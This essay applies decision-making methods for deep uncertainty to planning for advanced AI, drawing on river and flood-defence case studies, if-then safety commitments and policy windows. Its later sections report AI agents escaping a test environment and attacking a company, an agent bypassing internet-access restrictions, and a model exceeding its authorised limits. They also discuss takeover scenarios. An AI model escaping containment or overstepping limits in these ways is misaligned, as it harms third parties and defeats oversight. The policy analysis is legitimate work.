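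People agree more about intermediate states than about final ones, though less than it first appears. Spreading advanced AI among many countries and companies makes a coup harder, but gives more people the means to build a biological weapon. Concentrating it in one careful project does the opposite. Supporters of both approaches say they want to keep options open. Even when everyone agrees on the state, an action meant to bring it about can have side effects that matter more. For example, verification equipment might open a security hole in data centres.

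The last reply is to build general capacity by training capable people, saving money, improving institutions and helping officials understand AI. This is a sensible response to not knowing what will be needed, because someone will be better able to provide it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend talent programmes and cheaper access to advanced models for researchers, alongside funding for the research areas they favour. The approach also overlaps with Leicht's advice to prepare people before writing detailed rules.

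But capacity helps whoever ends up using it. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI safer. The technique also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, which brought more money into the AI race. Researchers still disagree about whether the world is safer as a result. Similarly, a government that understands AI better may regulate it more wisely or compete more effectively. A young researcher trained in AI safety may later work on making models more capable.

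If the foundation builds capacity until 2030 by saving money and training staff, it will still have to choose between projects then, with less time to discover any mistake. It may know more by then, but that depends on whether someone has tried something and recorded the result. If it started the testing office now and published what the staff expect to find, it would get a kind of evidence that surveys and games can't provide.

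## How can one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

An insurer can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but it knows from long records roughly how many will, so it can set premiums by expected value. A foundation planning for AGI has no such records. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of the following:

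- the model, meaning how the main forces that shape the future affect one another
- the probabilities to put into the model
- the value of the possible outcomes

People disagree about all of these in the case of AGI. Researchers dispute whether a shortage of chips would halt an intelligence explosion, and forecasters' median dates for AGI are decades apart. Even people who expect the same future may disagree about how much economic growth to give up for a slightly lower risk of AI takeover.

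*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) begins with a distinction from a 1957 textbook between decisions under risk, where each outcome has a known probability, as in roulette, and decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are completely unknown or even meaningless. Most decisions about AGI fall between the two. For example, the foundation's staff may be confident that the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 5 and 70 percent, but have no good reason to narrow the range.

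### What different rules recommend

Suppose the foundation can now scale down both of its projects, so that splitting the budget no longer wastes money. The staff score each option by how much good it would do if AGI arrives early (by the end of 2030), in the middle period (2031 to 2040) or late (after 2040). The scores are invented. Verification scores zero if AGI arrives early because the technology won't be ready, and the office scores low if AGI arrives late because governments would probably have set one up by then anyway.

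| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing office | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Verification technology | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Split budget | 35 | 40 | 55 |

If each date has a probability of one third, verification has the highest expected score, at 46.7, followed by the split at 43.3 and the office at 33.3. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the office comes first with 41, just ahead of the split at 40.5, and verification comes last with 33.

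People often give scenarios equal weight when they have no reason to think one is more likely than another, but the result then depends on how they divide the future into scenarios. If the staff divide the early case into "by 2028" and "2029 or 2030", with the same scores for both, and give each of the four cases a quarter of the weight, the split comes first with 41.25. If they divide it into three instead, the office comes first with 44, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

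A more cautious foundation could ignore probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case. The lowest scores are 10 for the office, 0 for verification and 35 for the split, so it would split the budget. The drawback is that only the worst case counts. If verification scored 34 in the early case and 1,000 in the other two, the foundation would still have to choose the split. The rule also doesn't help if every option has the same terrible worst case, and AI takeover could follow any of these grants.

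The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores. A foundation that puts more than half the weight on the best score would choose verification, and one that puts less than half on it would choose the split. The scores in between don't affect the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar objection to the version for people who consider many sets of probabilities reasonable. Only the most optimistic and most pessimistic sets affect the choice, even if one option does much better than another on the moderate sets.

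Another approach is to minimise regret, which is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved if AGI arrived at the same time. If AGI comes late, for example, the office scores 10 and verification scores 90, so the office's regret is 80. The foundation finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option with the smallest one.

| Regret | Early | Middle | Late | Largest | Largest if a research institute is also available |
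|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing office | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Verification technology | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Split budget | 25 | 10 | 35 | 35 | 75 |

The split wins comfortably, with a largest regret of 35. Now suppose someone proposes a research institute that would score -10 if AGI comes early (because it would take staff from urgent work), 0 in the middle period and 130 if AGI comes late. Its largest regret is 70. The late score of 130 increases every other option's regret if AGI comes late, so the split's largest regret rises to 75 while verification's stays at 60. To minimize its largest regret, the foundation should now switch from the split to verification because of a proposal it will reject.

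This violates a principle named after the statistician Herman Chernoff: an option worth choosing from a long list should still be worth choosing after other options are removed. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington exercise, illustrates the principle with desserts and has students construct a violation like the one above. The split would achieve exactly what it would have achieved before, so the foundation still has the same reasons to fund it. This is also a reply to anyone who could defend the switch by saying that the institute shows how much good the money might do if AGI comes late.

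### Doing well enough across many sets of probabilities

The staff could also consider every way of dividing the probability among the three dates and work out how often each option is best. Martin Starr proposed this rule, the domain criterion, in 1966. If all the divisions count equally, verification has the highest expected score on 61 percent of them, the office on 26 percent and the split on 13 percent, though the split's expected score is never far below the highest.

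Lempert and colleagues recommend looking for strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. One version, robust satisficing, is to count how often an option is good enough instead of how often it is best. If the foundation considers an expected score of 35 good enough, the split passes on every set of probabilities, verification on 73 percent of them and the office on 42 percent. If it requires 45, verification passes on 55 percent, the split on 33 percent and the office on 15 percent.

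So the result depends heavily on the threshold for "good enough", and Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the writings of Lempert's group about how to set it. A foundation may have a natural threshold, such as the minimum that would justify its existence. If it doesn't, staff should set one before they see the scores, because afterwards they could pick one that gives the answer they already wanted.

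Mogensen and Thorstad defend counting how often an option is "good enough" by comparing the rules to elections in which each set of probabilities is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite. In their example, 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax wins. When voters can approve every policy they find acceptable, most of the 60 percent will approve both versions, so the tax no longer wins because of a split vote. This is a good reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule, especially in AI policy, where many proposals are variations on the same idea.

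### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions involve far more than three scenarios. Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND around 2000, uses computers to examine hundreds, thousands or millions of them. Analysts begin with a list of candidate policies, the uncertain factors outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and a model relating them. They then simulate every policy in every future and look for the conditions under which each policy fails. Finally, they revise the policies and simulate again.

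The foundation could pick four uncertain factors: when the window closes, how much states want an agreement, how far companies cooperate and how much other funders give. With five possible values for each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 futures. Suppose verification fails in 400 of them. In 250 of these, the window closes before the technology is ready, which happens for two of the five closing dates. In the other 150, the technology is ready in time but too few states want an agreement. Company cooperation and other funders' giving don't affect whether verification fails.

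The staff now know what to work on. They could hire more engineers so that the technology is ready sooner, or pay for diplomacy that makes states more likely to want an agreement. They would then simulate the revised project in the same futures and in new ones designed to make it fail. Revision can also produce options that nobody had considered. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes planners who discover new layouts for flood walls this way.

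People can compare policies without first settling on probabilities, then work out which probabilities would favor each policy. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and the two together, using a model with many uncertain settings. They tested 1,611 combinations of settings, found the five settings that mattered most, and mapped which policy was better for different probabilities. Using both taxes and subsidies was better if severe damage from climate change was at least moderately likely and if technologies were at least moderately likely to get cheaper or more attractive as more people used them.

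The foundation can do the same with its table. Let *e* be the probability that AGI comes early, and suppose the middle and late cases are equally likely otherwise. The expected scores are then:

- testing office: 20 + 40*e*
- verification technology: 70 - 70*e*
- split budget: 47.5 - 12.5*e*

Verification is best if *e* is below about 39 percent, the split is best from 39 to 52 percent, and the office is best above that. Two colleagues who estimate *e* at 20 and 35 percent therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should fund verification.

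### The Colorado River

One of the most extensive uses of the method was on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. In 2010 the federal Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began studying whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. Nobody knew how climate change would affect its flow. Analysts took possible flows from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models, then combined them with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. They simulated the dams and reservoirs month by month in each of the resulting 23,508 futures.

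One test of success was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Under existing management, it fell below that level in many futures. The computer search showed that in most of these, the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The first figure is the amount the states had divided among themselves in 1922. Planners therefore had two figures to watch, which is more useful than a general warning about climate change.

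The analysts then tested four packages of measures. In futures where the flow declined, Lake Mead spent the fewest years at critically low levels under the broadest package and under one designed for reliability. These cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that conserving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater consistently helped. The states could start on these measures without agreeing on a climate forecast.

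The study also found futures in which none of the packages would be enough. Bloom later calculated that if a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30 percent likely, the region would probably need something more drastic, such as water markets or new technology. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) points out that the drought has since been unexpectedly long and severe. The drought shows why planners should consider many futures, but not whether the method led to better decisions, since nobody knows what the states would have done without it.

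The river was also easier to model than the transition to AGI. The Bureau already had a detailed model of the dams, and water behaves the same way whatever politicians believe about it. Nobody has a comparable model of how companies, governments and AI systems will affect one another. If the foundation's model wrongly assumes that better verification makes states more willing to sign a treaty, all 625 of its futures will contain that mistake. The foundation could run several models with different assumptions, but these may still miss important possibilities that nobody has thought of.

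### Info-gap theory

RAND also lists info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, among the methods for deep uncertainty. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls short of that minimum. They choose the option that can tolerate the largest error.

Suppose the foundation's best estimate of *e* is one third and it requires an expected score of at least 40. The office falls short at that estimate. Verification stays above 40 until *e* reaches 43 percent, so it can tolerate an error of about 10 percentage points. The split is the better choice because it can tolerate an error of 27 points. If the foundation requires a higher score, it has to accept a plan with less room for error. At 45, the split falls short even when the estimate is exactly right, and verification can tolerate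 an error of about two points.

This calculation is easy and shows how much tolerance for error one gives up by aiming for a better outcome. Its weakness is that it starts from a best estimate, which may be far from the truth when uncertainty is deep. An option that can tolerate moderate errors around an estimate of one third may do badly if *e* is actually 90 percent.

### What people have applied to AI

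Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies by robustness, meaning how little they depend on when AGI arrives. They want planners to prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Some investments should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from an approach unlike today's. Governments can invest in forums for international coordination and in the experts, testing and monitoring that supporters of early preparation favour. AI companies can invest in safety research, and research funders in better forecasting and measurement. Sarma and colleagues expect these investments to last because they build up institutions instead of depending on one kind of AI.

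Other policies make sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period. Imposing strict safety requirements in the near future assumes that AGI will come soon, whereas waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it won't. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to state such assumptions openly and to reconsider the policies as evidence arrives.

The distinction is useful, but some of the investments listed as robust are less so than they appear. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of these preparations will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. The value of an international forum that takes six years to set up depends on when AGI arrives as much as the value of the foundation's verification technology does. The foundation's testing office more easily qualifies as a robust investment.

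An investment can also be robust to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive but not to disagreements about values. Sarma and colleagues recommend that support for American AI research and computing infrastructure continue whatever people believe about timelines, because stopping and starting is expensive and could let competitors get ahead. Someone who wants a worldwide pause would consider that support harmful whenever AGI was due. Lempert's definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about the value of outcomes, so a policy that only one side wants is not fully robust.

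*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. Planning around a single forecast leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence. Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making instead, and proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file their intended responses to a shared set of scenarios. People can tell one another what they would do in a disaster even if they never agree on how likely it is.

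Experiments on climate cooperation offer some indirect support for sharing plans. Players in these games could avoid a catastrophe if together they contributed enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha expects similar behavior from AI companies that disagree about where the danger begins. However, the games did not test a registry, and he calls his own proposal tentative.

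Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly wants rules for courts, ministries and other public bodies that would still work if AI progress slowed, continued at its current rate or sped up. OECD researchers have concluded that the evidence can't rule out any of these. An agency would classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the work and how easily people could reverse an error, and would review its rules every three or six months. It could do most of this now without a forecast, although frequent reviews take up the time of the few officials who understand AI.

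These proposals are untested frameworks. Xavier says he offers no empirical test of his. There is little evidence that Robust Decision Making succeeds in the long run, because it is too new for anyone to have seen how decisions with effects over many decades turned out. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them. There is plenty of evidence that traditional prediction fails under deep uncertainty, but that doesn't show that Robust Decision Making works better than other alternatives.

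### Does robustness bring the probabilities back in?

Any claim that a policy succeeds in most futures depends on how the futures are counted. Verification failed in 400 of the foundation's 625 futures, or 64 percent. If the staff had listed one more late closing date and one fewer early one, it would have failed in 325, or 52 percent. Counting each future once has the same effect as giving each an equal probability. Operational researchers who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972 acknowledged that choosing the option that leaves open the most acceptable outcomes is the same as maximising expected value with equal probabilities, if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0.

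Using many sets of probabilities doesn't obviously avoid the problem. If someone thinks the right probability of early AGI is equally likely to be 20 percent or 60 percent, the two average to 40 percent. That person then has a single probability and could maximise expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robustness by arguing that averaging makes sense only if one of the sets is correct and we don't know which. When the evidence is poor, perhaps no set is correct, and it is reasonable to keep an open mind across all of them. The share of sets that favour an option is then like the share of a committee that votes for it, which isn't the probability that the committee is right.

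They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for analyses that count futures, as most do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

The objection is therefore convincing against treating the number of futures in which a policy succeeds as evidence of its merit, but it is much weaker against searching for the conditions in which a policy fails. The foundation learned that verification depends on when the window closes and whether states want an agreement, which would be true however it had listed the futures. Staff must then judge how likely those conditions are, but they can do so openly and need only enough precision to choose between the options.

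Suppose two members of a foundation's staff disagree about the chance of early AGI, with one putting it at 30 percent and the other at 60. By the first person's estimate, verification is best, with an expected score of 49, compared with 43.75 for the split and 32 for the office. By the second person's, the office is best with 44, compared with 40 for the split and 28 for verification. If the foundation funds the split, the first person will think it has given up about five points and the second will think it has given up four. If it funds either person's first choice, the other will think it has given up at least 16.

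## How should a plan respond to warnings and crises?

The two colleagues who split the budget don't have to treat the decision as final. They could agree now on what evidence would make them move the money, and get ready to move it. This is adaptive planning, and the foundation could do it in five steps:

1. Act now on what already seems worthwhile. The foundation splits its budget.
2. Choose signposts, which are the facts to watch. Staff decide to follow how long a task AI agents can complete and whether the United States and China are discussing inspections.
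3. Set a trigger for each signpost. If the two governments open formal talks, the foundation will review whether to put all its money into verification.
4. Prepare the next move. Staff find engineers who would join the project and agree terms with them.
5. Start that move early enough for it to take effect before anyone needs it.

One version of the method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, gives each action a sell-by date, after which it will no longer meet the planners' goal. The date depends on future conditions, so an action might last a century if the climate changes little but only a few decades if it changes a lot. Planners then map which actions can follow which, and look for a first action that leaves several good options open.

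### London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects 1.42 million people from tidal flooding with walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close across the river when a dangerous tide is coming. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes ten signposts, from sea level to public attitudes. One signpost, the number of barrier closures, has a clear limit of 50 a year on average, because more frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance.

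The Environment Agency checks the signposts for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its guide *Taking an adaptive approach*. If the sea rises faster than expected, the walls must be built sooner but to the same height. If projections of sea-level rise increase a great deal, the agency can switch to another pathway. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what changed at the first full review.

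| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea was rising about as fast as the original plan assumed, so the date for the new barrier stayed at 2070. But *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the barrier would have to close more often, which suggested raising the walls upstream sooner so that it could stay open on more tides. If the agency had watched only the sea, it could have missed the growing strain on the barrier. People planning for AI could make that mistake if they track what models can do but ignore, say, how often a company's staff have to step in to stop an agent.

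The agency also decided to choose a barrier ten years earlier than planned, while keeping the date when the barrier must work. This allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. It will keep every option open until 2040 because their costs and benefits turned out to be more similar than it had thought.

A good trigger is useful only if someone can pay for the response. The Thames plan will cost an estimated £16 billion and has a funding gap, according to *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding*, from the engineering institution IET. The Thames is also an easy case in one respect, because planners have decades to notice a mistake.

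### Where to put a trigger

Planners can set a trigger by working backwards from when the response must be ready. Suppose a government wants trained inspectors in place before AI agents can complete projects that take a skilled person six months, or about 1,000 working hours. It needs six months to decide and a year to hire and train the inspectors. If the length of the projects agents can complete doubles every four months, it will double four and a half times in those 18 months, a 23-fold increase. The government should therefore start deciding when agents can complete projects that take a skilled person about 44 hours.

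If horizons double every two months, the same calculation gives a trigger of about two hours. Models have already passed that, so the government would need to start at once. But if it wrote the rules and recruited the inspectors beforehand, it would need only six months in all and could wait until horizons reached about 350 hours in the slow case or 125 hours in the fast one. It would then have much better evidence when it decided.

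Early triggers also cause false alarms. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving next year, and a test gives a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger is coming and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The chance of a warning is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26 percent, and fewer than a third of those warnings will be real. If a second, independent test of the same quality also gives a warning, the chance of danger rises to 64 percent. A sensible plan might respond to the first warning with more testing and to the second with expensive measures. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while failures to warn let harm build up unnoticed.

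Sarma and colleagues doubt that any AI milestone should set off an automatic response. Models have passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to specify thresholds in advance, argue about their significance once AI crosses them, and can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond. Sarma and colleagues prefer that milestones prompt planners to reassess their plans. For example, planners who assume that AGI is far off should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks alone, or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

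A promise to reassess is easier to keep than a promise to act, but the reassessment may not lead to any action. A government could reduce that risk by naming a default response that takes effect unless officials publish their reasons for choosing another.

The right trigger also depends on the problem. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want evaluators to have access to models before release. They add that officials should check whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. For workforce policy, they suggest waiting for changes in employment. That trigger could fail if AI automates much office work at once, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time for retraining to help.

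### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a particular way if a trigger occurs. In the form Karnofsky (2024) describes, a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment if necessary. For example, a company might promise to protect a model against theft by foreign governments before the model can help make biological weapons.

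The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that people can accept such a promise without agreeing that the danger is near. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed versions, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. According to Transformer, a group of prominent researchers wanted governments to do something similar by listing possible conditions and matching them to possible policies.

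Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards required for each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

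The argument may be correct, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. A company's promise to stop is worth little if the company will drop it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions, five of them made between February and July 2026. Some of the revisions added outside scrutiny. In April, for example, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

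OpenAI kept its risk threshold and released a model that had reached it. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but it delayed the release by weeks at most.

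OpenAI paused training after incidents. After its agents attacked another company in July, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access in September, OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model that was due for release in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. By late November it had released another flagship model. Anthropic no longer promised to pause, but it also suspended some risky training for several weeks that summer.

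The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests a way to check whether people are moving their thresholds. It lists triggers for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI appearing to deceive people or pretending to share their aims. Models have since done or nearly done the things on the list, so the post argues that companies should pause now. Some 2020 thresholds would have been badly chosen, and people have learned enough since then to justify changing a few. But a company that has abandoned every threshold it reached should at least explain why each one was wrong.

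An AI company that reports a dangerous capability may lose customers to a rival, whereas the Environment Agency gains nothing by misreading the tide. Mengesha notes that companies also resist precise triggers because ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. He suggests requiring them to post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. A leading developer's bond would have to be enormous to outweigh the profit from carrying on. Each company could instead promise to stop on condition that its main rivals do too, but it would need a way to verify that they had stopped.

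These commitments may have had more effect through legislation. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A state law stays in force even if a company rewrites its own policy.

### How a policy window opens

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He described three largely separate streams, in which people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and elections or changes in public mood alter what politicians will support. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it often closes quickly. Advocates usually need to have a proposal ready before a crisis, because if they start writing one afterward, they will miss the window.

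American drug law fits this account well. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, and in June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and it remains the basis of American drug law.

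Even after a terrible event, a ready proposal can fail. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators from both parties proposed wider background checks on gun buyers. The proposal failed in April 2013, when it won 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that an event changes policy more when organised groups already exist to press for change. Scientists and engineers had long campaigned for buildings that could survive earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and Congress focused more on relief after them.

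Laws made after a disaster can also weaken as people forget it. The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to impose stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed five years later. Examples like these show how policy windows work, but we can't use them to estimate how often disasters open one, because people forget many of the disasters that didn't lead to laws.

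### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack continued for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to a September opinion article in Common Dreams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported other hacking incidents involving their systems.

Some proposals were ready. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Frontier Act, which would require the largest developers to be open about their models, accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents promptly. They must have done some of the work before Hugging Face disclosed the attack a week earlier. In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were preparing a stronger bill that would let the government block unsafe models and make developers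 liable if they failed to guard against catastrophe. The bill by Sanders and Casar to prohibit superintelligence went further, with prison terms of up to 20 years for individual developers.

Public alarm peaked almost two months after the breach. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His post had 153 million views in 36 hours. A few days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the breach and warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay.

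President Trump and the Speaker of the House, whose support mattered most, lacked the political will to act. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Speaker sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections, although more than a hundred Democrats had asked him to keep them in Washington. Common Dreams therefore expected Congress to leave AI legislation until January 2027.

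The measures adopted that autumn needed no vote in Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In October New York's city council held a hearing on AI risk, with witnesses from the companies.

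State law also changed, but the breach couldn't have caused the most important changes. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, seven months before the breach. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so people may mistake it for a response to the events of 2026.

The breach very likely caused OpenAI's August pause, since the company was responding to its own agents' behaviour. It also gave Amodei a concrete example, but he was worried about accelerating progress too and might have written a similar essay without it. The accord is harder to explain because it came eleven weeks after the attack and less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Coxon's resignation and the hacking disclosures had all drawn attention to the same danger. Most likely, the breach made the problem credible, later events made it politically urgent,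 and the president's opposition to regulation kept the response voluntary.

The policy window may still be open, since in November Amodei outlined legislation and Sanders again called for a pause. Kingdon noted that some windows open on a schedule, such as when new legislators take their seats. The Congress that meets in January will have several bills to choose from, but Trump can still veto any that it passes.

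### Haste, and warnings that never come

A foundation can prepare for a crisis without knowing when it will happen. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that each year there is a 25 percent chance of an incident that makes legislators willing to act for three months, and that a good bill takes nine months to write. A foundation that starts writing after the incident will be too late, but if it already has a draft, it has a 58 percent chance of being ready for at least one such incident in three years. If legislators then adopt the bill 20 percent of the time, and the bill would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a good path, the draft adds an expected 0.58 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.06 points. That is about half the testing office's score of 0.112. If the draft costs $1 million and the office $20 million, the draft does about ten times as much good per dollar.

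The same readiness can produce bad law. In Kingdon's account, advocates often start with a favourite solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. After a breach by escaped agents, a legislator might revive an old bill that does nothing about how companies contain agents during tests. Leicht points out that governments have made some of their most reckless decisions in response to disruptions such as mass migration and war.

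Expiry dates are an imperfect protection. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 permanent. By the time a rule comes up for renewal, agencies may depend on it and officials may fear being blamed if they let it expire. It would help if the original law also required an independent review before any renewal and said what the review should measure.

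A plan that waits for a clear warning may respond too late or not at all. Leicht thinks that once companies have widely deployed AGI, so many alarming things will happen that politicians will struggle to tell which ones matter. Even a warning that moves them to act may come too late for governments to build the capacity they need. People may also get used to incidents. If AI agents escape several times and do little damage, the next escape may attract less attention, even though the agents will be more capable.

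Some dangers may give no warning. Suppose a government will restrict AI training only after a serious incident, but a third of the paths to AI takeover include no such incident beforehand. On those paths, the restrictions would never take effect before the takeover, however well the government had prepared them. The Thames plan avoids this problem by requiring the agency to choose a barrier by 2040, even if there has been no alarming flood. A government could likewise set a date for adopting its AI restrictions unless evidence shows they are unnecessary, and use triggers only to bring that date forward.

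## How do the main strategies for the whole transition compare?

A government that has set a date for restricting AI training still has to decide what the restrictions should achieve, such as preventing superintelligence or only gaining two more years for safety research. Five strategies for the whole transition had prominent supporters in 2026: prohibit superintelligence everywhere, slow its development, keep the United States ahead of China, let rival states deter one another, or make society resilient enough to adapt as AI improves. The foundation's verification technology would be essential to some of these strategies and nearly useless to others, so its staff need to know what each one assumes.

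### Prohibiting superintelligence

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing to prevent extinction. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, using deterrence and the West's control over advanced chips. Other AI development would continue. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would impose such a ban in Britain and require the government to seek an international one.

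Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI takeover. The United States and China would lead it, and its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
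- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the first rule would forbid training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

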